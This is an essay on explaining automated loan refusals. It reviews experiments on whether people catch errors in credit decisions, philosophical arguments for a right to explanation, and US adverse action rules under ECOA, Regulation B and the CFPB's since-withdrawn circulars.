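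A false reason can be worse for that applicant than no reason, because with no reason she would at least know that she hadn't been told why. If the letter blames her debt-to-income ratio, she may spend a year paying off debt, with no cause to suspect that a sentence about her religion made the difference. A reviewer at the bank may also accept the explanation, since the reason is sensible and the ratio is correct. Mayne and colleagues warn that systematically unfaithful explanations would create an illusion of transparency.

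The strength of this objection depends on what went wrong. In a case of discrimination, a fluent letter may leave out the only fact that matters, and race or religion may have played a part even if the letter doesn't mention them. With a data error like Anna's, even an unfaithful letter can help, as long as it mentions the false entry.

The lender can test the reason by removing the entry and asking the model again. But a language model's answers can vary, so the lender would have to run both versions many times and compare the approval rates.

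## How people use the explanations they are given

Even if the lender's letter mentions the debt-collection entry, Anna still has to read that line, realise that the debt isn't hers and object. Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, and the University of Warwick tested whether people manage this (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Credit where credit is due*). They asked 8,860 British adults to judge five decisions on credit-card applications. Three of the decisions were wrong, and one of the cases was very like Anna's.

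### Five decisions, four explanations

For each decision, participants read an applicant's profile and a message from the lender with the result and an explanation. Their instructions were to imagine being the applicant, assume that the profile was true, and remember that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes. They then accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for each correct answer.

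The researchers built the lender's model themselves. It was a small decision tree, fitted to real credit files, that predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. These were the five cases:

1. A correct approval. The applicant earns £40,000 and has no debt-collection accounts or late payments.
2. A correct refusal. The applicant earns £21,117, has four debt-collection accounts and is using 96% of her credit limit.
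3. A refusal based on wrong data. The lender's message lists one debt-collection account, but the profile shows none.
4. A refusal that relies too much on one feature. The applicant does have a debt-collection account, but she earns £180,000 and is using 11% of her limit. The model looks only at the account.
5. A refusal that ignores a relevant feature. The applicant earns £280,000, but the model looks only at her debts, late payments and use of credit.

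Each participant received one type of explanation throughout:

- The data list showed all six items the lender held, whether or not the model had used them. It gave the source of each item and the average for past applicants.
- The feature list showed only the features the model had used for this applicant. It said how important each was and whether it had made approval more or less likely, much like a feature attribution with words instead of numbers.
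- The combined list added the sources and averages to the feature list.
- The combined list with the rule also stated the exact test that the model had applied. In the case with wrong data, the rule was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt-collection accounts in the last 24 months.

### More detail, worse judgement

People who saw the plain data list did best, judging 82% of cases correctly. The table gives their results, and the change in percentage points for each of the other groups:

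| Case | Data list | Feature list | Combined list | Combined list with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant feature ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

The explanations made no significant difference when the decision was correct, but when the model's reasoning was wrong, every fuller explanation made people more likely to accept the error.

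For an error like Anna's, two of the fuller explanations helped slightly, and probably more than the table suggests. The lender's message told applicants that it would reconsider only if they gave a valid reason, so the researchers asked those who challenged a decision to pick their reason from a list. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), 69% of challengers with the data list correctly said that their data were wrong, compared with 80% of those with the feature list. Multiplying these figures by the shares who challenged gives the proportion of all participants who both challenged the decision and gave the right reason, which was about 64% with the data list and 76% with the feature list.

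The feature list looks worse by the same calculation when the model ignored the applicant's income. About 31% of people with the data list challenged that refusal for the right reason, compared with about 16% of those with the feature list. The absence of income from the feature list should have been a clue, but people seem to be bad at noticing what a list leaves out.

### Understanding the model

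The fuller explanations, which had made people worse at spotting a badly reasoned refusal, helped them see what to change. The researchers showed everyone the correct refusal again and asked which change to the profile would most likely lead to approval. With the data list, 67% chose the right answer, fewer debt-collection accounts, compared with 83 to 85% with the other explanations. So an applicant who wants recourse may need a different letter from one who wants to contest the decision.

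People understood the lender's procedure less well. All the messages said that the algorithm did not reject anyone by itself and only helped staff find risky applications, but only 46% of people with the data list chose the correct description of its role. The figure was 12 points lower among those who saw the rule. The rule ended with the instruction to reject the application, which may have suggested that no person was involved.

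People also felt better informed than their answers justified. Of those given the data list, 62% said they had enough information, compared with about 78% of those given the rule, who made the most mistakes. The share who felt confident about challenging a decision was 72%, and 4 to 6 points higher with the fuller explanations. Belton and colleagues treat this as a gap between confidence and ability. However, according to the annex, people were asked how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision *if they thought it was wrong*. Someone could truthfully answer "very confident" and still be poor at telling which decisions are wrong.

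Other studies have found similar gaps. After giving only an introduction, Schmude and colleagues asked their 24 interviewees how well they understood the system they were about to discuss. Only four said they did not understand it well. The interviewees varied a lot in how much detail they could give to support their answers.

### Why the rule did harm

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for their results. One is that a simple error is easier to see when there is less to read. In the case with wrong data, the data list had six rows and the feature list had only one, which contained the error. This fits a 2021 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people given more information about a model were worse at detecting its mistakes. If this is right, the advantage could disappear with a real credit model that uses dozens of features, because its feature list would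 be long too.

The other suggestion is that people who see a model's logic check whether it was followed and stop asking whether it makes sense. For example, someone reads that the limit is 0.5 debt-collection accounts, sees that the applicant has one, and accepts the refusal. The best evidence for this is a comparison of the two combined lists, which were identical except that one included the rule. Adding the rule reduced detection by 12 points when the model relied on one feature and by 5 points when it ignored income. Detection fell by 2 points even in the case with wrong data, where the rule worked as intended but was applied to a false number.

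The wording of the messages may also have affected the results. Only the data list came with a warning that the algorithm does not always consider all the information shown. This warning nearly describes the error in the fifth case, so it may explain some of the data list's lead there. It can't explain the harm done by the rule, since neither of the combined lists included the warning.

### How far the results apply

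The 92% detection rate is probably higher than a real lender should expect, because participants could find the wrong entry by comparing the lender's message with a profile they knew to be true, shown on the same screen. Anna would have to compare the letter with her own memory, and she might wonder whether she had forgotten a bill.

The cases in which the model's reasoning was wrong are harder to interpret, because the researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched their own predictions of who would miss a payment. The applicant with £280,000 had also paid late once, had paid off only 2% of her credit and was using 80% of her limit. Some of the people who accepted the decision to refuse her may have had a reasonable view of the risk that differed from the researchers'.

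The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. Belton and colleagues left out such a group because they expected to learn little from people judging decisions they knew nothing about. They also stress that the applicants were invented, that the model was far simpler than a lender's, and that firms may not present decisions in this way. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They had not just been refused a loan they needed, and they could challenge a decision with one click.

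### Trust in wrong answers

Some smaller experiments did include people who saw no explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems, so they were in roughly the same position as a loan applicant who can't check a lender's reasoning.

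The participants judged 57% of the answers correct when they saw only the answers, and 66% when they also saw an argument for each one. The paper concludes that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But judging by the published figures, acceptance rose much more for right answers (from 61% to 75%) than for wrong ones (from about 53% to 58%). The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation.

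Showing people arguments both for and against each answer worked best. They accepted about 47% of the wrong answers and 68% of the right ones. With only 25 people in each group, differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. Still, a lender could try something similar by telling applicants what counted for and against them.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of thought that contained deliberate flaws. Their trust in the model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, and those who reported more trust found fewer of the flaws. This is a correlation, so trust may make people careless, or finding a flaw may lower their trust. A refused applicant usually starts out disagreeing with the conclusion, which could make her read more carefully than most participants in these studies, but could also make her reject a sound explanation.

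Results on a system for predicting crime were more discouraging. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports two studies of appropriate trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. No type of explanation improved appropriate trust compared with no explanation. In the first study, one type did increase how much people said they trusted the system, but this did not happen in the second. A company that measured only reported trust might have concluded from the first study that its explanations worked.

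### Fairness and the wish to appeal

People want explanations for reasons other than catching mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Each participant made eight choices. The systems differed at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what they offered applicants. The table shows how much each feature raised a system's chance of being chosen:

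| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The value people placed on explanations and the value they placed on appeals each changed by less than 5 points between the best and worst error rates. If people wanted them mainly to correct errors, they should have valued them more in a system that made more errors. Wang and colleagues think people may value a fair procedure partly for its own sake, as a sign of respect. They acknowledge that people may instead lose faith in the appeals process itself when a system makes many errors.

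The job seekers were told only that the explanation was "meaningful", so they were choosing based on that label. The FCA's participants read actual explanations, and the ones they found most sufficient led to the most errors. People do want explanations, then, but knowing this is little help in deciding what to put in them.

Earlier research also found that explanations affect how fair a decision seems. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which clear, individual reasons made decisions by both people and machines seem fairer, and narrowed the gap between the two. The style of explanation can also matter. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues showed people several styles of explanation for the same loan or insurance decision. Explanations that pointed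 to a similar past case tended to seem the least just. But a refused applicant normally gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with. Belton and colleagues also read the 2018 results as showing that the style matters less than the kind of decision.

Feeling fairly treated can make people more tolerant of a bad system. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports a loan-approval game in which participants accepted a less accurate system more readily if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. A lender could therefore reduce complaints about a poor model by explaining it well, even if the model made just as many mistakes.

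Whether an explanation leads someone to appeal depends on what they find in it. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said an American interviewee in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020). Another pointed out that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal. Both outcomes are useful if the explanation is accurate. The FCA's results are worrying because the fuller explanations led more people to drop challenges that the researchers considered justified.

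### Certificates instead of reasons

Most people board a plane without knowing how it works, because they trust the authorities that certify planes and pilots. *Social Explainability of AI* (Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues) tested whether information about oversight could build trust in AI in the same way. The study showed online advertisements to 350 people in the UK, with different explanations of the AI system's choice.

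A technical explanation gave percentages for factors such as search history and time of day. A certification statement said only that the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, had certified the AI. Other statements promised to respect the user's privacy or to delete data after 24 hours. Some of these social explanations also mentioned one technical fact, such as an earlier search for carpentry tools. Participants then rated, from 0 to 5, their confidence in the system and how much they liked using it for decisions.

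When shown the technical explanation, people who rated their own digital skills as excellent trusted the system more, while those who rated theirs as satisfactory trusted it less than any other group did. Social statements about oversight and privacy worked better for less skilled people. Adding the one technical fact to these statements raised trust further, including among people with weaker skills. The type of social statement made no clear difference, so there is no evidence that a certificate works better than a promise. Trust was low throughout, averaging 2.3.

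Kroeger and colleagues acknowledge that an advertisement is very different from a loan refusal, and they warn that an explanation can lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Their experiment couldn't detect this because it included no wrong decisions. A certificate would contain nothing about the entry on Anna's file. It might even discourage her from checking the entry, though this study couldn't test that because its participants had nothing to check. Job seekers in the American experiment valued an independent audit only about half as much as an explanation, so they seem to have recognized the limits of general oversight.

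### People who have really been refused

In April 2023, Ipsos polled 2,236 British adults about applications for credit other than mortgages. The Money and Pensions Service's *One in five UK adults declined for credit in a year* (2023) reports that lenders had refused 19% of them in the previous 12 months. The reasons these applicants most often remembered being given were a poor credit history (38%), repayments they couldn't afford (28%) and too much other credit (19%). Only 10% said that nobody had told them why.

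Most refused applicants in Britain remember being given some reason, but Anna would not know from "poor credit history" which entry to look for. Asked what would help next time, 42% wanted a tool that shows their chances of acceptance and 38% wanted tips on improving their credit score, both of which are requests for recourse. The published results do not include how many people thought the refusal was a mistake, or whether any of them got it reversed.

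People who are refused a loan may have little time or money for a dispute. For *Credit baseline research* (2020), Colmar Brunton asked people in New Zealand about refusals in 2019. Of 37 people whom lenders had refused a short-term loan, 80% cut back on essentials such as groceries, about half asked family or friends for money, and 35% applied to another lender. The listed responses do not include asking the lender for reasons or challenging the decision, so the survey doesn't show how common either was, and the groups are too small for precise estimates. But someone who needs money for a household bill may find it quicker to apply elsewhere than to argue, even when the first lender was wrong.

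*What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) asked recent job applicants what a rejection letter should contain. The applicants wanted to know about the successful candidates and the main factors in the decision, though they emphasized these less when answering in their own words. The paper also cites earlier research in which telling rejected applicants how their test scores compared with those of successful applicants made the process seem fairer but harmed their self-image. Participants who judge an invented applicant in an online experiment don't face that harm.

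These surveys record what people remember, want and do after a refusal. None tested whether giving refused applicants different explanations affects who finds a real error. A lender could test this by varying the letters it already sends and comparing how many customers in each group get a wrong entry corrected. It would also have to audit a sample of unchallenged refusals, since customers who miss an error don't complain about it.

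## Why a correct explanation may still make no sense to the person

Suppose Anna's lender had sent her its SHAP attributions relative to the average applicant: −80 for income, −180 for the collection entry and +25 for account age. These numbers are correct, but she couldn't tell from them alone what a collection entry is, why the lender thinks it matters, or what sort of reply might change its decision.

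The list is a technical explanation: it describes how the model turned Anna's data into a score. An explanation has social intelligibility if it lets the affected person see the decision as based on reasons she can assess and answer. "We don't lend to people with unpaid debts, because too many of them fail to repay us" meets that standard much better, since Anna could reply at once that she has no unpaid debts. But it is a worse technical explanation, because the lender approves people with an entry if they have the higher income and an old account.

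### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that people tend to confuse two complaints about models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can work out in their head how it would treat a given person. It is nonintuitive if people can understand a rule but have no idea why it should hold.

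A simpler model or a post-hoc explanation can help when a rule is too complex to understand, but neither helps much when the rule is already simple but strange.

Selbst and Barocas discuss a study that found that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer. An employer who screened applicants this way could explain a rejection by saying, "You would have got an interview if you had used a different browser." The applicant could understand and even check this explanation, but still have no idea what her browser has to do with the job.

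People are good at inventing connections. An executive at the company behind the browser finding suggested that people who install a browser are informed consumers who make active choices. This may be true, but a plausible story is weak evidence. Selbst and Barocas saw this with the image classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. While writing their article, they disagreed about which animal had stood in the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

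If the browser rule predicts well, an employer might ask why it should give up the rule just because nobody can make sense of it. Selbst and Barocas take this objection seriously, since much of the value of machine learning lies in finding patterns that people would never have thought of. But a rule that predicts past cases well can still mislead. In a well-known example, a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The records were accurate, but these patients survived more often because they went to hospital and received treatment sooner. A hospital that treated them as low-risk might have taken away the care that kept them alive.

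Doctors could spot that mistake because they know how asthma affects breathing. If the model had instead linked skin cancer to survival, they wouldn't have known whether to believe it. Rejecting every strange rule would throw out some true ones, but accepting them all would let errors through. Requiring rules to rest on causes rather than correlations wouldn't solve this problem, because real causes of human behaviour can be just as surprising.

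Selbst and Barocas therefore look outside the model. They want developers to document how they defined the problem, which values and constraints shaped their choices, and which alternatives they considered. Organisations could publish this documentation or hand it over in a lawsuit. Few rejected applicants would read it, but a lawyer or regulator could use it to find out whether anyone had a good reason for the browser rule.

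### What people expect when they ask why

Technical explanations often lack features that everyday ones have. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed research on everyday explanations from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. A main finding is that people ask why something happened rather than something else they had in mind, even if they don't mention the alternative. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, add that such a question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases.

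Anna might be thinking of a colleague who got the loan but also earns less than 30,000 euros and has an equally old account. In that case, her collection entry fully explains the different decisions. If her colleague also has a collection entry but earns more, the difference in income explains them. SHAP's results depend on the reference applicant in the same way, so this research suggests choosing a reference that fits the person's question.

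People also expect to hear only a few causes. Miller describes the choice of causes as biased, which is harmless between friends but less so when a lender is choosing. A statistical pattern alone tends to leave people unsatisfied. Someone told that "applicants with collection entries repay less often" is likely to ask why. Miller's survey suggests that the lender should explain the pattern itself, for example by saying that people already behind on one bill have less money to spare for another.

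Finally, people normally explain things in conversation, adapting to what the other person seems to know already. In *Mind the Gap!*, Keenan and Sokol (2023) observe that computer scientists have widely adopted contrasts, in the form of counterfactuals, but have mostly neglected conversation. They argue that a single explanation, however carefully optimised, may fail because people differ so much in what they know and want. Anna would first ask "What debt?" about the collection entry, and somebody has to be there to answer.

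Software that lets people change their data and see the result is only a partial substitute. Selbst and Barocas warn that users of a complicated model may settle on the simplest rule that fits the few cases they have tried. Even the short formula Anna's lender uses could mislead someone this way. An applicant with no entry and an old account would see that a higher income adds 100 points to their score, and might tell Anna to expect the same, but it would add 200 to hers.

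### Causes and justifications

Someone who asks "Why?" may want a cause or a justification. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) separates causal explanations, which describe what brought an action about, from normative explanations, which give the reasons in its favour. Intentional explanations are a third kind, and give the reasons the person acted on. If Aruna doesn't collect her friend from the airport because she is ill, her illness is the cause, whether or not she considered it as a reason.

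Anna's score was low mainly because her file contained the value D = 1. That explanation is true no matter who ran up the debt. To justify the decision, the lender would have to show that Anna left a debt unpaid, that people who do so often fail to repay loans, and that it may reasonably turn them away. The first claim is false. This is why an explanation can be faithful to the model even when the decision is indefensible.

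Critics of explanation requirements reply that human decision-makers are opaque too. A loan officer can't describe what went on in her brain, and her account of her own motives may be wrong. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Esposito (2023) calls it a double standard to accept such accounts from people but demand to see the inner workings of machines. Huang and Grote report similar complaints from philosophers that a right to explanation would require more openness than is usual in public policy or even good science.

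This is a good argument against demanding the model's inner workings, but not against demanding reasons, which customers expect from loan officers too. In Esposito's own view, people never have access to one another's thoughts, and an explanation succeeds if the other person understands enough to respond, object or elaborate. A list of point values would often fail that test. Vredenburgh also avoids the double standard, because her argument covers any powerful institution that people can't avoid, whether or not it uses computers. She adds that algorithms should meet requirements at least as strict as those for people, since software can produce some explanations with little effort.

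Esposito's test is incomplete, though, because she accepts explanations that differ from what the algorithm did, and a false explanation can be very easy to respond to. An applicant could successfully dispute a reason that played no part in the decision. An explanation must therefore be faithful to what the algorithm did as well as socially intelligible.

### Compliance without effect

Lenders could satisfy a legal duty to explain and leave their customers no wiser. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, calls this a "regulatory fiction" and argues for it in three steps:

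1. "Explanation", in the technical sense, is a term that arose from the needs of AI developers.
2. Consumers need knowledge that they can act on, so that they can understand the system and protect their interests.
3. Neither the raw output of explanation methods nor the bare statement that a lender used AI gives them such knowledge.

He concludes that a right to explanation should be read as a right to a justification. He isn't suggesting that lenders tell people less.

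The first premise fairly describes practice. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed organisations that used these methods and found that most local explanations went to engineers. But a method's origin doesn't determine who can benefit from it, and "explanation" had an ordinary meaning long before developers adopted the word. The premise is a reason to suspect that the methods might suit consumers badly, but it doesn't prove that they do.

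The second premise is ambiguous, though few people would reject it. Knowledge that helps someone get the next loan may be useless for disputing the last refusal. Górski mentions both purposes, but his proposal is better suited to disputing a refusal, because an applicant can challenge a justification but may not learn from it how much more she needs to earn to get the next loan.

Most of the argument depends on the third premise. Górski cites earlier work, partly his own, in which lawyers saw texts that highlighted the passages that had mattered most to a classifier. The lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument and weren't sure what to make of the highlighting. He is probably right that most borrowers could do little with a statement that their age contributed 40% to a rejection. But he also counts counterfactuals among the technical methods, and "You would have got the loan without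 the collection entry" is raw output that Anna could use immediately. In the FCA experiment, too, a list of the features the model had used helped people identify wrong data, although the researchers had translated the numbers into words. So the premise holds for bare weights and formulas, but much less well as a claim about all technical explanations.

Górski thinks a proper justification sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and connects them to the decision by argument. He takes the courts as his model. Nobody expects judges to describe the brain activity behind their rulings, but a judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit-scoring agency should likewise have to give its own reasons.

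A higher court can examine a judge's reasons and overturn the judgment if they don't support it. A lender's letter usually gets no such review, so a bank could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it decides. Górski would even let language models draft these justifications from the case data and the output of technical explanation methods, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. Technical explanations would then serve as evidence for the justification, which seems a better use than printing them in a letter.

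Better wording still won't cover everything people need. Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*, borrow the term "sociotechnical gap" for the difference between what people need in their social setting and what technology can support. They doubt that anyone can close it for good, because technical systems are too rigid to follow people's changing needs. They recommend mapping the gap in each setting instead. In one of their cases, a company spent 5 million dollars on software to recommend prices to its sales staff. A single sale was typically worth between 500,000 and 2 million dollars, and too high a price could drive a client away for years.

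Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed explaining such recommendations by telling users who had done what, when and why. Similarly, Anna would learn more from knowing who reported the debt, when, and whether anyone had checked that it was hers than from seeing a more precise weight. However, Ehsan and colleagues studied AI-supported work. Unlike a refused applicant, a salesperson can ask a colleague or ignore the recommended price.

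### Acting on one's own behalf

Vredenburgh asks why anyone should be owed an explanation. On her account, people have a right to something if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and doesn't burden others too much.

She means people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid. In one of her examples, Washington, D.C. used a complex, proprietary model to identify poorly performing teachers. Some lost their jobs and couldn't find anyone to explain why.

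Vredenburgh argues against giving people evidence of wrongdoing instead of explanations, using the case of Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder who kept failing personality tests. Behm learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Without such help, most people in Behm's position would not have known what the score meant or why an employer might be wrong to use it. They would have needed to hear the employer's reasons for using the test before they could challenge them.

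Simple explanations may leave out what matters, complex ones may be useless without an expert, and tailoring them to each person could be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions give general descriptions of their rules and the reasons behind them, and that people have experts and advocates at no charge, much as welfare claimants have had caseworkers. An expert or advocate who sees many cases can also notice patterns that a single applicant could not.

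Explaining a system's general rules can be useful. An Australian program for detecting overpaid benefits treated people's annual income as if they had earned it evenly throughout the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigns had publicised this method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. General rules would help Anna less, because knowing that the lender considers income, unpaid debts and account age wouldn't show her that her file contains an unpaid debt. She or an advocate would need to see the file.

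Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can give the explanations people have reason to want, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes instead. There is a good case for this when deciding whether a lender should use a model at all. Huang and Grote point out that experts establish a model's reliability from its overall track record, and that the public can reasonably rely on assurances from competent experts, as it does in science. An applicant could not check a model's reliability herself. But a lender with an excellent record can still be wrong about Anna, and that record gives her no way to challenge its decision.

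Accuracy can also conflict with explanation. Vredenburgh accepts that complex models sometimes distribute benefits more fairly, and that simplified rules can give people an illusion of understanding. She would therefore make the requirement depend on the type of decision. For high-stakes decisions that impose harms or concern something people are entitled to, she would rule out systems that leave people no chance to learn how to comply, but more abstract explanations may be enough for those that distribute benefits. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, are harsher about post-hoc methods, which they call "fool's gold". They would prefer organisations to use interpretable models where appropriate and admit openly that these may be less accurate.

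Explanations may also help people game the system. An applicant who hears about the browser rule can install a new browser in minutes without becoming any more likely to stay in the job. Selbst and Barocas expect people to do this whenever they stand to gain more than they lose by faking a feature, but they see no general answer to whether machine learning makes gaming easier. They add that people who change their behaviour sometimes acquire the quality the organisation was looking for, which shouldn't count as gaming.

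Vredenburgh would reduce gaming by telling people both the rules and what tends to bring about the outcome itself, such as repaying a loan. This fits the simulations by König and colleagues, in which advice aimed at real improvement kept working after the model was retrained. The risk of gaming also comes mainly from advice about future applications. Telling Anna about the entry would not let her fake a clean record, because the entry comes from an outside register and the lender can check what she says about it.

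Other philosophers question the foundation or scope of the right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though explanations can sometimes serve important purposes. Vredenburgh already concedes part of this with the sliding scale. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power rather than the individual's interests. He holds that people must be able to know how those who govern them use power, and challenge them if need be. Citizens would then have a claim to explanations even if no system had ever turned them down, but this argument fits a welfare agency more easily than a small lender.

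Vredenburgh doesn't think explanations are always the best remedy. Without an appeals process, a person who knows why an agency refused her benefits still can't get the decision overturned. Where people depend heavily on a single route to something they need, it may be better to open other routes than to explain that one more thoroughly. If lenders used a variety of scoring models, for example, an explanation of any one model would matter less. But this variety wouldn't help Anna much if all the lenders consulted the same debt register.

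## What lenders must tell refused applicants and bank supervisors

If Anna had applied for her loan in the United States, she would have had a legal right to know why she was refused. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from refusing people because of their sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, age and other grounds, and required lenders to tell refused applicants why. The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments expected the explanations to discourage discrimination and teach people where their credit fell short. It also wanted applicants to have a chance to correct the mistake when a lender had acted on wrong information, as Anna's did.

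A lender that refuses an application must send the applicant a letter called an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The letter can either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them, in which case she learns them only if she asks.

### What counts as a reason

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or a failing score, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022). A lender that told Anna only "Your score was too low" would therefore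 break the law.

The regulation's official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with credit, as in the commentary's example of a car's age. They don't have to explain the connection or say whether a factor was too high or too low, so "length of residence" is enough, without "too short".

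So the law requires lenders to give their actual reasons for a refusal, but requires very little to help applicants make sense of those reasons. If a lender refused someone because of her web browser, it would have to tell her that the browser mattered, but not why.

Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists about two dozen reasons to tick and leaves a space for others. Anna's lender could tick "Collection action or judgment" for the entry on her file. The closest match for her income is "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but that would be inaccurate because the lender's formula doesn't include the amount she asked to borrow. The lender would do better to write "income" in the space.

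### Picking reasons from a points table

Under the commentary, a lender may pick reasons from a score by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reporting the factors on which she falls furthest below it. The average can be that of all applicants or only of those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Lenders may also use other methods that give substantially similar results.

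With an ordinary points table, this is simple subtraction. But Anna's lender deducts 100 points for the combination of a lower income and an entry, so it would first have to assign that deduction to one feature or the other.

The lowest passing score that anyone can actually get is 500. If the mix of applicants is the same as before, four-fifths of the people with that score have a lower income, no entry and a new account, and the rest have a higher income, an entry and an old account. Anna's shortfalls are then as follows, with a minus sign where she did better than average:

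| 100 points counted under | Comparison group | Income | Collection entry | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Narrowly approved | 20 | 220 | −40 |
| Entry | All applicants | 50 | 210 | −25 |
| Income | Narrowly approved | 120 | 120 | −40 |
| Income | All applicants | 140 | 120 | −25 |

The entry can be by far the biggest reason, tie with income, or come second, even though the formula and Anna's data stay the same. The SHAP values relative to all applicants fall in between, at 80 points for income and 180 for the entry.

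This doesn't matter much for Anna, because a notice with two reasons would include the entry in every case. It matters more when a model has fifty features and the lender reports four of them.

### Picking reasons from a machine-learning model

A complex model has no table of points to subtract from. A lender can instead proceed like this:

1. Choose a reference, such as the applicants who narrowly passed.
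2. Compute each feature's attribution relative to that reference, for example with SHAP.
3. Set aside the features that helped the applicant, and add up the attributions of closely related ones.
4. Translate the largest remaining items into standard phrases.
5. Put up to four of them in the notice.

The first step affects the answer, as it does with any attribution, and the fourth can make a correct answer wrong. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's score because her card balances have risen quickly over three months. If the lender's list of phrases contains only "balances too high", the lender will give her a reason that sounds specific but is false.

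### The Bureau's two circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, addressed complex models in a circular in May 2022. The ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported the Bureau's position that the duty is the same whatever the technology, and that a lender can't excuse itself by saying that its system is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a footnote, the Bureau said that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to check those approximations, and that this might be impossible with less interpretable models. This implies that a lender might have to give up a model it can't explain.

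Returning to points tables would make refusal letters clearer, but it could also lead to more mistaken refusals. The *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), from the US research organisation FinRegLab, lists fewer mistaken refusals among the benefits of machine learning in lending. An applicant whom a machine learning model would have approved loses more from being refused than she gains from a clearer letter.

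In September 2023 the CFPB issued a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023). It states that lenders may not tick a reason on the sample form unless it accurately and specifically describes what their model did. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, for instance, the lender could not give "insufficient income" as the reason. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of how she spent her money would generally have to identify the behaviour, since "purchasing history" is too vague.

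The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Its Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), lists them by number among the 67 documents withdrawn. The Bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. It said that many of its documents had gone beyond the law, but its examples concerned other subjects, and it did not argue that either circular was wrong. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

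Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that the Bureau issued a new Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. Liput runs a risk-management company and wrote in a mortgage trade magazine, and his report remains unconfirmed. The contents he describes closely resemble those of Circular 2022-03, and the two numbers differ by a single digit, so he may have misdated the old circular. The Bureau could also have reissued it, since the withdrawal left that possibility open. Without a published text, I would treat both circulars as withdrawn.

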